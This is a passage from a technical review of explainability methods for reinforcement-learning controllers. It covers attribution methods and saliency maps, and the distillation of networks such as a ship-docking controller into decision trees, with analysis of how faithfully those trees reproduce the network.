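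An explanation took an average of 0.036 seconds for the Trondheim docking controller and 0.21 seconds for a network that balances a pendulum, measured over 250 states on a laptop-class processor. Gjærum and colleagues argue that this is fast enough for live use because people need longer than that to take in the explanation. But the docking explanation had so many inputs and outputs that they found it easier to present as a table than in words, and a seafarer with seconds to decide might not have time to read it. They did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the vessel better.

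### States that cannot occur

The pendulum network's three inputs are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the pendulum's free end, x and y, and the angular velocity. The free end moves on a circle, so x² + y² = L², where L is the pendulum's length. A counterfactual search that favours changes to one input at a time will often change x but not y, which would require the pendulum to change length. Gjærum and colleagues obtained such counterfactuals. When they replaced the two coordinates with the angle and rebuilt the tree, every counterfactual was physically possible. The alternative is to add x² + y² = L² to the optimisation as a constraint.

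They expect redefining the inputs to be much harder for the docking vessel, whose inputs depend on each other in more complicated ways. For example, a vessel 5 m from its berth cannot be 300 m from the nearest obstacle, because the quay is itself an obstacle, but changing the two distances independently can easily produce that state.

Position and velocity are linked more loosely. A vessel could be 2 m from the quay and heading for it at 5 m/s, but a competent controller would never let that happen. Training may have included few such states, or none, so the network's commands in them are largely accidental. An explanation that relies on those commands describes the network's behaviour in a situation that will not arise. Gjærum and colleagues made this objection to LIME and SHAP in an earlier paper on the docking controller. They added that SHAP assumes the inputs are independent, which is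 often untrue for robots.

Kernel SHAP can test the controller on impossible states even when the background set contains only recorded ones. It keeps some values from the state under study and fills in the rest from a recorded state, so it can combine the distance from one moment with the speed from another even if the two could never occur together.

One way to account for such links is to tell the method which inputs cause which. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared Kernel SHAP with a variant called causal SHAP. Their network controls a robot arm that moves a lever. It has eight inputs, including the joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, which the joint angles partly determine. The analyst gives causal SHAP a causal ordering of the inputs, so when the method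 sets a joint angle, the distances change accordingly.

At one moment when the arm was pushing the lever, causal SHAP gave more credit to the joint angles, and Kernel SHAP gave more to the distances. To take an extreme case, suppose a network used only the distances. Kernel SHAP would give the joint angles no credit. Causal SHAP would give them some, because bending a joint moves the gripper, which changes the distances and so the command. Kernel SHAP is therefore more useful to a programmer who wants to know which inputs the network's formula uses, and causal SHAP to a mechanic who wants to know what a loose joint would do.

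Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition. Agreement with intuition is a weak test of an explanation, because a network may work in an unintuitive way, and a good explanation should then be unintuitive too. The causal ordering also forced them to declare some causal links they knew or suspected to be false, such as an effect of the other joints on the gripper.

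### Commands that act together

The methods explain one output at a time, but a plant responds to all of its commands together. On the docking vessel, for example, a stern thruster set to 50 kN at 90 degrees produces the same push as one set to −50 kN at −90 degrees. An attribution for the force alone would compare a large positive command with a large negative one, although both have the same effect on the vessel. The engineer can avoid this by computing the combined forward force, sideways force and turning moment from all five commands, and then explaining those.

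A power-system study has the same difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management*, Nejati Amiri, Annaz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to run a simulated microgrid in Ongole, India, during a cyclone. The microgrid has solar panels, wind turbines, a 780 kWh battery and three groups of consumers with different priorities. They used LIME on three decisions from one day, one with the battery idle, one with it charging and one with it discharging. For each decision, they explained the charging and discharging commands separately.

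In the idle case, the battery's charge, the renewable generation and the net power all favoured discharging, but demand from businesses, the middle-priority group, nearly cancelled them out. Nejati Amiri and colleagues conclude that this balance led the network to leave the battery idle. However, their simulator blocks discharging whenever renewable power covers the demand and blocks charging whenever it does not, so only one of the two commands can take effect in any state. It also stops discharging when the battery is down to 20%, whatever the network commands. LIME explains only the network and cannot detect these rules, one of which may have kept the battery idle instead.

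The microgrid's inputs also depend on each other by definition. The network receives the renewable generation, the three demands and the net power, which is the generation minus the sum of the demands. If LIME raises the generation by 10 kW and leaves the other four inputs unchanged, the net power no longer matches the generation and demands. Nejati Amiri and colleagues describe the standard sampling procedure and mention no step that would prevent this.

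The paper names renewable generation as the most influential input, but it also reports that the businesses' demand had the most influence on the idle decision and the battery's charge had the most influence on the charging decision. Three decisions are too few to rank the inputs for the whole controller. The paper also says that the explanations built stakeholders' trust, but it reports no test with stakeholders.

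### SHAP, LIME and model trees on the docking controller

Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees on the Trondheim controller in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, and discussed how well each suits the task. Gjærum and colleagues conclude from this work that methods that fit a new local model for every explanation are often too slow to use while the vessel is moving.

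Computing exact Shapley values requires the controller's command for every subset of inputs treated as present, and nine inputs have 2⁹ = 512 subsets. If 100 background states are used to fill in the missing values, one explanation takes up to 51,200 runs of the network. A modern computer can manage that for the docking controller, but each additional input doubles the work, and twenty inputs would need more than 100 million runs. Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs because it samples only some of the subsets, but the sampling introduces some random error. The time LIME takes depends mainly on the number of samples and how long the black box takes to compute each output. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a large collection of decision trees, using 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes for an image-recognition network.

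A linear model tree needs a lot of computation beforehand and very little afterwards. Once someone has built it, the program only has to find the region that contains the current state and read off the linear formula there. Gjærum and colleagues turn the formula's coefficients a into attributions by computing, for each input f,

I_f = a_f·x_f / Σ_j |a_j·x_j|

For example, if the pole's tilt is θ = 0.3 and its rate is ω = 0.4, no clipping occurs and the two terms are 0.6 and 0.2, so the tilt contributes 75% of their sum and the rate 25%.

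This formula also has a baseline of zero for every input, so an input that is zero gets zero importance, however large its coefficient. For example, when the vessel is exactly on its desired heading, the heading error gets no importance, even if the controller would react strongly to the smallest deviation. For a linear formula with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as a_f·(x_f − average of x_f), so the two methods differ only in their scaling and baseline. This may partly explain why *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a student thesis, found the tree's attributions comparable to SHAP's.

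The tree's speed is an advantage on board, but its attributions describe the tree and apply to the network only as far as the tree matches it. LIME and SHAP query the network itself for each decision, which is slower. A developer examining one manoeuvre afterwards has time for that and may prefer it.

### From one decision to a story about behaviour

Users of these methods usually want to explain more than a single instant. They want to say that the vessel slows down because it has recognised the quay, or that the battery charges because a storm is coming. Researchers disagree about whether attributions can support such claims. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial compressed air at three levels: averages over many states, plots of how an input's attribution varies with its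 value, and single decisions. The plots help engineers judge whether the controller has learned a physically plausible relationship. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) rejects SHAP for reinforcement learning, arguing that the attributions are unstable because a controller's behaviour depends on sequences of states and actions.

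The rejection goes too far for a network without memory, such as the docking controller. Its command depends only on the current nine inputs, so with a fixed baseline, the same inputs always give the same exact Shapley values. The objection does apply to narrative explanations of why the controller acted. The vessel may reverse its thrusters now because doing so in training earned more reward a minute later, and dividing the present command among the present inputs cannot express that reason.

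Researchers have tested explanations of this kind most directly on video games, where the usual one is a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about game-playing networks that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

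Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by moving objects within a modifiable version of the games. This kept every screen legitimate, whereas most saliency methods blur or mask pixels and so produce screens that the game could never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The saliency maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation was that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the wall to the left and grew stronger when they moved it to the right. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so the tunnel's presence alone could not explain it.

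In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the network was using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The network's reward fell by an amount that depended on the change, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The maps correctly identified the score as important, but they did not show how the network used it or which changes would reduce its reward.

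Tests gave little support to the third explanation, that the Amidar network responds to enemies that come close, although it had looked plausible to people viewing the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency were weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments covered two games and one type of network, so they do not show how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong. A controller with nine named inputs also avoids one source of error, because nobody has to guess whether a bright patch of pixels represents a tunnel.

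Later work has improved the testing of saliency maps more than the testing of people's interpretations of them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games, checking whether the maps depended on what the network had learned and whether removing the highlighted parts of the screen affected its decisions. A map can pass both tests even if someone's interpretation of it is false. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises saliency maps for explaining an action from the current state alone, leaving out plans, goals and outside events. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes their use in reinforcement learning as primarily exploratory, and cites Atrey and colleagues on how rarely anyone tests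 the interpretations by experiment.

Such an experiment would take little effort for the docking controller. If an attribution suggests that the vessel brakes because of the distance to the nearest obstacle, a developer can move a section of the simulated quay 20 m back, leave the berth where it is, and run the approach again. If the vessel still brakes at the same point, the explanation was wrong.

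## How is a whole controller copied into a readable surrogate?

A surrogate is a second controller, simple enough to read, whose commands stay close to the network's across its whole working range. LIME, by contrast, fits a readable formula to the network's commands around a single state. An engineer can study the surrogate in place of the network, or run it alongside the network to explain each command.

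The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Choose the states that the copy should cover, such as all positions within 400 m of the berth at normal speeds.
2. Query the network for its command in a sample of those states.
3. Fit a readable model to the resulting pairs of states and commands.
4. Let the model control the simulated plant, and record the states it reaches, especially where it goes wrong.
5. Query the network in those states too, add the answers to the data and return to step 3.

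Steps 2 and 5 need only a black box that answers queries. Step 4 also needs a simulator, or a real plant that can withstand a bad controller. An investigator who has only a voyage log can fit a model to it once but can go no further.

### Why the network's own runs are not enough

Fitting a surrogate only to recordings of the network's own runs, without the rest of the loop, can let small errors grow. The network docks well, so the recordings contain little except good approaches. If a small error by the surrogate puts the vessel a few metres to one side of every recorded track, the surrogate has no training data for that position. Its next error is then likely to be larger and to carry the vessel further from the recorded tracks.

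When errors compound like this, there can be far more of them than the copy's error rate suggests. Suppose the copy gives a wrong command in one of every thousand states along the network's path, and an approach takes 800 steps. The copy would give 0.8 wrong commands per approach on average if the errors stayed isolated, but about 250 if it never recovered from its first error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound: a copy with error rate ε in the states that the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, so a task twice as long can bring four times as many.

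One demonstration of the problem used a racing game in which a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. A linear formula learned to imitate the steering from a tiny version of the screen. Training the formula on more of the person's laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against one because it had no examples from that position.

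The proposed remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. In the first round, the expert drives and the engineer fits a copy to the recorded states and commands. In each later round, the copy drives, the expert gives the command it would have chosen in every state the copy reached, and the engineer fits a new copy to all the data so far. At the end, the engineer keeps the copy that does best in validation. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

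*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the method as an interactive form of ordinary imitation, in which the expert judges whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, supplies a better one. The method is well suited to copying a neural network, which can easily answer a few thousand more queries, whereas a human expert would have to label thousands of situations that the learner reached.

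DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can cost. If J is the total cost of a run, the best copy satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error that a single model of the chosen kind could achieve over all the states collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When the mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². Docking has both kinds of state, because a poor command is easy to correct in open water but can end the attempt beside the quay.

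### VIPER: weighting mistakes by their cost

Basic DAgger counts every wrong command equally. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong command has worse consequences. VIPER copies a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that leads to a command. They wanted a tree mainly because existing tools can prove properties of trees much faster than properties of networks.

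VIPER uses the network's value function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the controller gives command a in state s and the network takes over from then on. V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses that command too. The loss for a copy that gives command a is

V(s) − Q(s, a)

The loss is zero when the copy agrees with the network, small when the copy issues a different but harmless command, and large when its command leads to a crash. The expected loss, summed over the states that the copy itself visits, equals how much less reward the copy earns than the network.

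Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why agreement with the expert can be a misleading measure of a copy's quality. A corridor has a large prize behind a trapdoor near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The expert walks left and drops through the trapdoor. One copy always walks left, so it agrees with the expert everywhere except at the trapdoor but wins nothing. Another always walks right, so it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but wins nearly as much. Counting disagreements ranks the first copy higher, while VIPER's loss ranks the second higher.

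Standard programs for fitting trees do not accept this loss, so VIPER resamples the training data instead. It draws states in proportion to a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is how much the worst available command would lower the expected score. In an invented docking example, the network's expected score is 9,000 points both in open water and 5 m from the quay. The worst command would reduce it to 8,990 in open water and to 2,000 near the quay. The weights are then 10 and 7,000, so the state near the quay is 700 times as likely to be drawn.

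The original experiments used games and small simulated machines. For the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that achieved a perfect score. The smallest tree DAgger produced with a perfect score had 7,967 nodes. For a cart balancing a pole, with only two possible commands, a tree with a single question was enough. But a simulated running robot, the "half-cheetah", needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read from beginning to end.

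VIPER also requires more than inputs and outputs. The values come from the training process, and the supplier of a sealed autopilot would have no particular reason to share them. When a network has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each command, but a product that outputs only its chosen command does not reveal those probabilities either. An engineer with a simulator and the reward function could estimate the values by trying alternative commands and letting the network finish each run, but this would take many runs for every state.

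Finding the worst command is easy in Pong, which has only three commands, but harder for a vessel with five continuous ones. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions, although Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for the half-cheetah, which has continuous commands.

More recently, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) also used a value function, in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. They start with a single linear formula for all states, then look for states where the copy's command has a low value and that lie far enough from the centre of their region. Clusters of these states become the centres of new regions, each with its own formula, and every state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. They report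 that a reasonably small set of formulas preserves most of the original controller's performance on standard test problems.

Deproost and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but it needs the network's critic, the part of the training system that estimates Q. It also ranks states by Q alone, whereas VIPER uses V minus Q. A vessel about to hit the quay has a low Q whatever the thrusters do, so the method may add regions for such states even where the copy does no worse than the network.

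### The linear model tree for the docking controller

For the Trondheim controller, Gjærum and colleagues used a method that needs no value function. They built a linear model tree, in which each leaf contains linear formulas instead of fixed commands. The building program starts with all the data in one leaf. To split a leaf, it tries each input f with a grid of evenly spaced thresholds t, fits formulas by least squares on both sides, and chooses the pair with the smallest total error:

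(f, t) = argmin [ loss(states with x_f ≤ t) + loss(states with x_f > t) ]

The loss is the squared difference between the network's commands and the formulas' commands. The program repeatedly splits the leaf where a split reduces this loss the most. It stops at a set number of leaves, or earlier if no remaining split would reduce the loss while keeping enough samples on both sides.

The pole controller from the previous section shows how this works and how it can go wrong. When the rate of tilt is zero, the command is 2θ, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. A tree with three leaves can reproduce it exactly: −1 for tilts below −0.5, 2θ between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1 above 0.5. For tilts spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single formula has a mean squared error of 0.036. Splitting at 0.5, as the three-leaf tree does, reduces the error to 0.025, but splitting at 0 reduces it to 0.021, so the program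 chooses 0. It then needs two more splits, at −0.5 and 0.5, and ends up with four leaves, two of which contain the same formula.

A greedy search takes the best immediate step, so it can miss a good split that becomes available only after a seemingly poor one. Finding the best possible tree is not practical for large problems. Gjærum and colleagues therefore added random variations of up to 2% to the thresholds and to the choice of the next leaf, so that repeated builds explore different trees.

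Each split uses only one input, which keeps it readable but makes the tree larger. When the pole's rate of tilt varies too, the clipping starts along the slanted line 2θ + 0.5ω = 1. Splits on θ or ω alone can only approximate that line in steps, so no finite tree of this kind copies the pole controller exactly. A single oblique split, which compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, would match the line. Gjærum and colleagues rejected oblique splits because they are harder to interpret and take much longer to build.

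They also limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. A tree whose leaves are all 15 questions deep has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves, and it uses as many of them for open water as for the berth. If the limit is on leaves, the tree can grow deep where the controller's behaviour is complicated and stay shallow elsewhere. The first docking tree had 681 leaves, the shallowest after 5 questions and the deepest after 15.

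*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) supports the same choice in a different application. It compared even and uneven trees with 3 to 31 questions as copies of a heat-pump controller. With enough questions, the uneven trees came closer to the original controller's reward than even trees of the same size.

Choosing the training data proved harder than choosing the splitting rule. Gjærum and colleagues first sampled states at random and built a tree from them. They then let the tree dock the vessel, added states from the failed attempts, and built another tree. They did this ten times, and the ninth tree did best on separate validation data. The procedure resembles DAgger, but its focus on failed attempts gives some extra weight to serious mistakes. It needs only a record of which attempts ended in a collision,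 but it does not separate the command that caused the collision from the harmless ones before it.

In their later work, Gjærum and colleagues made the program search the inputs in an order that follows the logic of a ship's guidance system:

1. the distances to the berth and the heading error;
2. the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle;
3. the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn.

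The program moves on to the next group of inputs only if it finds no acceptable split in the previous one. The contact flag was left out. Because the program had fewer candidate splits to try, it built a 50-leaf tree in 118 seconds instead of 171. The ordered trees were smaller and matched the network's commands more closely. They are also easier to follow, because questions about the vessel's position come before questions about its speed.

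With this ordering, Gjærum and colleagues no longer considered the repeated sampling necessary. They built the new trees from the network's own runs, starting from 800 different points. Ross and colleagues warn about this kind of data, but it is less of a problem when the tree only explains the network's actions. The network then controls the vessel while the tree runs alongside it, so the tree receives the states that the network reaches and its errors cannot move the vessel. Drift becomes a risk again if the tree takes over control.

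How well a copy works may also depend on how robust the original network is to noise. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two networks to the same target score on each of three small control problems and measured how well each coped with noise. They then fitted linear model trees to the networks' Q-values. The copy of the more robust network usually performed better. They had expected this, reasoning that copying introduces noise and that a robust strategy tolerates it.

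### How readable is a tree with 681 leaves?

Each leaf of the first docking tree has five formulas, one per command. Each formula has a coefficient for each of the nine inputs and a constant, so the 681 leaves contain 681 × 5 × 10 = 34,050 numbers, about a fifth as many as the network contains. The later trees use eight inputs, so each formula has nine numbers. The last column of the table gives the length of a printout with 50 formulas to a page, not counting the questions.

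| Tree | Leaves | Questions before a leaf | Numbers in the leaves | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no ordering | 681 | 5 to 15 | 34,050 | 68 |
| Later version, no ordering | 467 | 3 to 16 | 21,015 | 47 |
| Larger ordered tree | 312 | 3 to 12 | 14,040 | 31 |
| Smaller ordered tree | 100 | 3 to 11 | 4,500 | 10 |

Whether 34,050 numbers count as readable depends on what the reader needs to do with them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three meanings of transparency:

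- A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every calculation, from input to output, in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training method, for example because they can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

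Lipton adds that simulatability may refer either to the whole model or to the calculation of one output, because a tree can grow much faster than the path through it. To reproduce one set of commands from the docking tree, an engineer answers at most 15 questions and evaluates five formulas, which takes a few minutes with a calculator, but nobody could keep all 681 leaves in mind. Gjærum and colleagues therefore call the tree decomposable but not simulatable, and they say the same of the later trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that a person can always list the rules behind a large VIPER tree's command but cannot do the computation unaided.

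Gjærum and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone should decide which of their trees to use, since none is simulatable. This treats readability as all or nothing. An engineer could check ten pages of formulas for suspicious signs in an afternoon but would probably not get through 68, so the smaller ordered tree might be worth some loss of accuracy for that purpose.

The coefficients of a decomposable surrogate can still mislead. Lipton warns that a linear model's weights can change with the choice of inputs. In his example, the link between flu and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Near the quay, the docking vessel's distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle shrink together, so least squares can divide their combined effect between them in many ways that fit almost equally well. A tree built from a slightly different sample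 could have very different coefficients and still give nearly the same commands.

The third term, algorithmic transparency, has changed its meaning. Gjærum and colleagues call a model algorithmically transparent if people can analyse it with mathematical tools, a definition that every linear model tree meets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires the mathematical process from input to output to be open to scrutiny. The docking network would meet that requirement too, because its researchers have every weight. The docking tree fails Lipton's original definition because the program that builds it is greedy and partly random, and can produce a different tree each time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three terms as levels, with every simulatable model also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That ordering is hard to maintain under Lipton's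 definition, because a greedy, random search can produce a tree small enough for a person to simulate.

### Other readable forms

The simplest alternative is a tree with a fixed command in each leaf. It has no coefficients to interpret, but it can output only as many different commands as it has leaves. Even with the rate of tilt at zero, it needs 20 leaves to copy the pole's command to within 0.05 over the range from −1 to 1, while a linear model tree needs three. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copies a pole-balancing network into such a tree and uses the number of leaves to measure how coarsely the copy divides up the force. Unlike the network, the copy does not hold the pole perfectly still, because its force jumps from one level to another.

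Engineers can also shorten a tree after building it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of a tree in steps and measures the reward after each one, so the user can see how much each simplification reduces performance. Its case for trees is weaker. It says that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural controllers, but one of the sources it cites, Lipton (2016), is a conceptual paper that argues trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

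Fuzzy rules avoid a decision tree's sudden jumps between leaves. A fuzzy controller might contain the rules "if the quay is near, thrust at −40 kN" and "if the quay is far, thrust at 20 kN", where "near" and "far" can each be partly true. At a distance that counts as 0.7 near and 0.3 far, the command is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22 kN. The rules read like ordinary language, but several can act at once, so a reader has to combine them to work out a command. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), a survey, classes fuzzy controllers as readable from the start, whereas most of the methods it covers simplify an existing network.

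Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. For the pole, it could in principle recover the whole controller in one line, max(−1, min(1, 2θ + 0.5ω)), which no tree with single-input splits can match. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts such expressions among the forms intended to be simulatable. But a short expression may not exist, and nobody knows of one for the docking controller. A formula that fills a page is no easier to understand than a large tree.

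A surrogate can also be a short computer program. Puiutta and Veith describe a method that first trains a network and then searches for a program whose commands match the network's as closely as possible. The designer supplies a sketch, which limits the search to programs with a certain structure. Its developers tested the method on a simulated racing car, where the program controlled the steering, acceleration, brake, clutch and gears. They considered only inputs with a defined meaning, such as a measured speed, not raw camera images. The docking controller's inputs have defined meanings, but somebody would still have to write a sketch that allows a program capable of docking well.

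## Does a surrogate that matches the outputs also behave the same in operation?

A surrogate can give almost the same commands as a network and still move the plant differently, so engineers need two measures. Output fidelity is how closely the two controllers' commands match when both receive the same states. Closed-loop fidelity is how closely the plant's motion under the surrogate matches its motion under the network.

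The kind of fidelity needed depends on how the surrogate is used. A seafarer who reads the docking tree's formulas while the network steers needs output fidelity only in the states the network reaches. An engineer who uses the tree to predict the vessel's path or to replace the network also needs closed-loop fidelity.

### How a command error becomes a difference in motion

The link is easiest to derive for a plant whose state is a single number x:

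x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

The network's command is u = −k·x. The surrogate's command differs from that rule by δ(t), which is never larger than ε in either direction. Both runs start from the same state. If d(t) is the gap between them, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(t+1) = (a − bk)·d(t) + b·δ(t)

At every step, the loop multiplies the existing gap by a − bk, and the surrogate adds at most |b|ε to it. As long as |a − bk| is below 1, the contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum:

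|d| ≤ |b|ε·(1 + |a − bk| + |a − bk|² + …) = |b|ε / (1 − |a − bk|)

With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the plant's state grows by 10% per step without control. If k = 0.6, the factor a − bk is 0.5, and the two runs stay within 2ε of each other. If k = 0.15, the factor is 0.95, and the runs stay within 20ε. The surrogate's output fidelity is the same in both cases, but the runs can drift ten times as far apart in the second because that loop removes only 5% of a deviation per step.

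These limits are for the worst case, in which the surrogate errs by ε in the same direction at every step. If the error alternates in sign instead, the gap settles at about 0.67ε in the first loop and 0.51ε in the second. Mean absolute error, the usual measure of output fidelity, is the same in both cases.

The derivation also assumes that the command error stays below ε in the states that the surrogate reaches, but engineers often measure the error in the states that the network reaches. Suppose the network's gain is 0.15 and the surrogate's is 0.09. For states between −1 and 1, their commands differ by at most 0.06. But 1.1 − 0.09 = 1.01, so under the surrogate the state grows by 1% per step. Starting from 0.5, it passes 1 after 70 steps and keeps growing, while the network has by then reduced it to about 0.014. A test on the network's own run would miss this growth, because the state shrinks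 during that run and the difference between the commands shrinks with it.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when commands are continuous, a copy's error in operation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bound of Ross and colleagues, under which mistakes grow with the square of the number of steps, counts commands as right or wrong, but a copy of a continuous command is almost never exactly right. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid this exponential growth.

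A copy that imitates the expert's recorded commands well can destabilise even a plant that is stable both on its own and under the expert, if the copy is a smooth function without randomness. The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and recordings that do not contain enough information to tell which plant the copy will control. Each expert stabilises its own plant but not the other, so a copy that imitates the recorded commands well destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a plant, the learned copies gave smaller errors than sending no command at first, but larger errors in the end.

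Someone who can query a network in any state and test the copy in a simulator is in a much better position than the learner in these proofs. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough. This may be why the 800 starting points used for the later docking trees helped, if they did.

### The docking trees under test

Gjærum and colleagues compared their first tree, which has 681 leaves, with the network in 1,000 episodes from random starting points. They stopped each episode at step 800. By then the vessel had usually arrived and was repeating the same few states, which the tree matches well, so longer episodes would have lowered the average error. The mean error for each command was between 7.6% and 9.3% of its range. The largest errors usually came early in the episode, far from the harbour, where the tree's commands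 followed the network's but were noisy.

The later trees, built by a program that searched the inputs in a fixed order, did much better. The table gives mean absolute errors. Gjærum and colleagues tested the last three trees on the network's own runs, so the figures measure only output fidelity.

| Command | First tree, 681 leaves | No ordering, 467 leaves | Ordered, 312 leaves | Ordered, 100 leaves |
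|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force, first stern thruster (kN) | 15.84 | 11.85 | 3.55 | 4.57 |
| Force, second stern thruster (kN) | 14.23 | 9.04 | 3.33 | 4.02 |
| Angle, first stern thruster (degrees) | 16.61 | 7.90 | 2.46 | 3.43 |
| Angle, second stern thruster (degrees) | 13.75 | 14.09 | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Force, bow thruster (kN) | 9.08 | 3.84 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| Share of the command's range | 7.6–9.3% | 3.8–7.8% | 1.3–2.1% | 1.8–2.7% |

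The tree with 100 leaves has less than half the error of the one with 467. Going from 100 to 312 leaves reduces the errors by another 17% to 28%, which seems a modest gain for three times as many formulas to read.

Most of the 312-leaf tree's errors are very small, but a few are much larger than the average. The standard deviation of the error is 2.1 to 2.8 times the mean absolute error, compared with about 1.25 times for a normal distribution centred on zero. Whether the large errors matter depends on where the vessel is when they occur.

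In closed loop, the first tree failed by touching the harbour about 3% more often than the network did. When the tree crashed and the network did not, the two paths were typically very similar until the end. Gjærum and colleagues conclude that the explanations remain useful in such episodes. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know why the vessel turned where it did, but the tree does not help a developer predict which approaches will end in a collision, because that depends on a small gap between the paths.

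For the later trees, Gjærum and colleagues show runs from difficult starting points. In the first, the vessel must back away and then straighten its heading while controlling its forward and sideways motion. In the second, it needs no turn but has to pass close to the edge of the harbour. The network completed both. According to the captions, all three trees failed the second run, including the 312-leaf tree with its average error of about 2%. Both ordered trees completed the first run according to the text, but failed it according to the caption. Selected runs cannot give a failure rate, but these show that a small average error does not guarantee a safe arrival.

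The effect of a command error on the vessel also varies from moment to moment. If a stern thruster points straight ahead and pushes with 100 kN, an angle error of 2.5 degrees adds a sideways force of 4.4 kN. The same error has no effect when the thruster is idle, but it counts equally in the table. Small errors in several commands can also add up. Gjærum and colleagues therefore compared the combined forces and turning moment on the vessel. The tree's totals were very similar to the network's, apart from sudden jumps when the vessel moved from one leaf's region to another's.

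A surrogate's docking rate does not measure its closed-loop fidelity. In one episode, the 312-leaf tree took a different route from the network, so its closed-loop fidelity was poor. It still docked, and its performance was acceptable, although it earned less reward than the network.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The first tree differed from the network most in episodes where the network failed. Gjærum and colleagues therefore suggest that if the tree runs alongside the network, a large difference between their commands could alert a person on watch.

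They offer three possible reasons for the pattern, and the value of the alarm depends on which is right. The tree may have had too little data from those states. The network's behaviour there may be too complicated for a tree of that depth. Or the network may never have found a good strategy for those states, perhaps because there is none, as when the vessel starts out moving too fast towards the quay. The disagreement comes from a weakness of the network only in the third case. In the other two, the alarm would go off because the tree approximates the network poorly, and a better tree would stop it whether or not the vessel was in danger.

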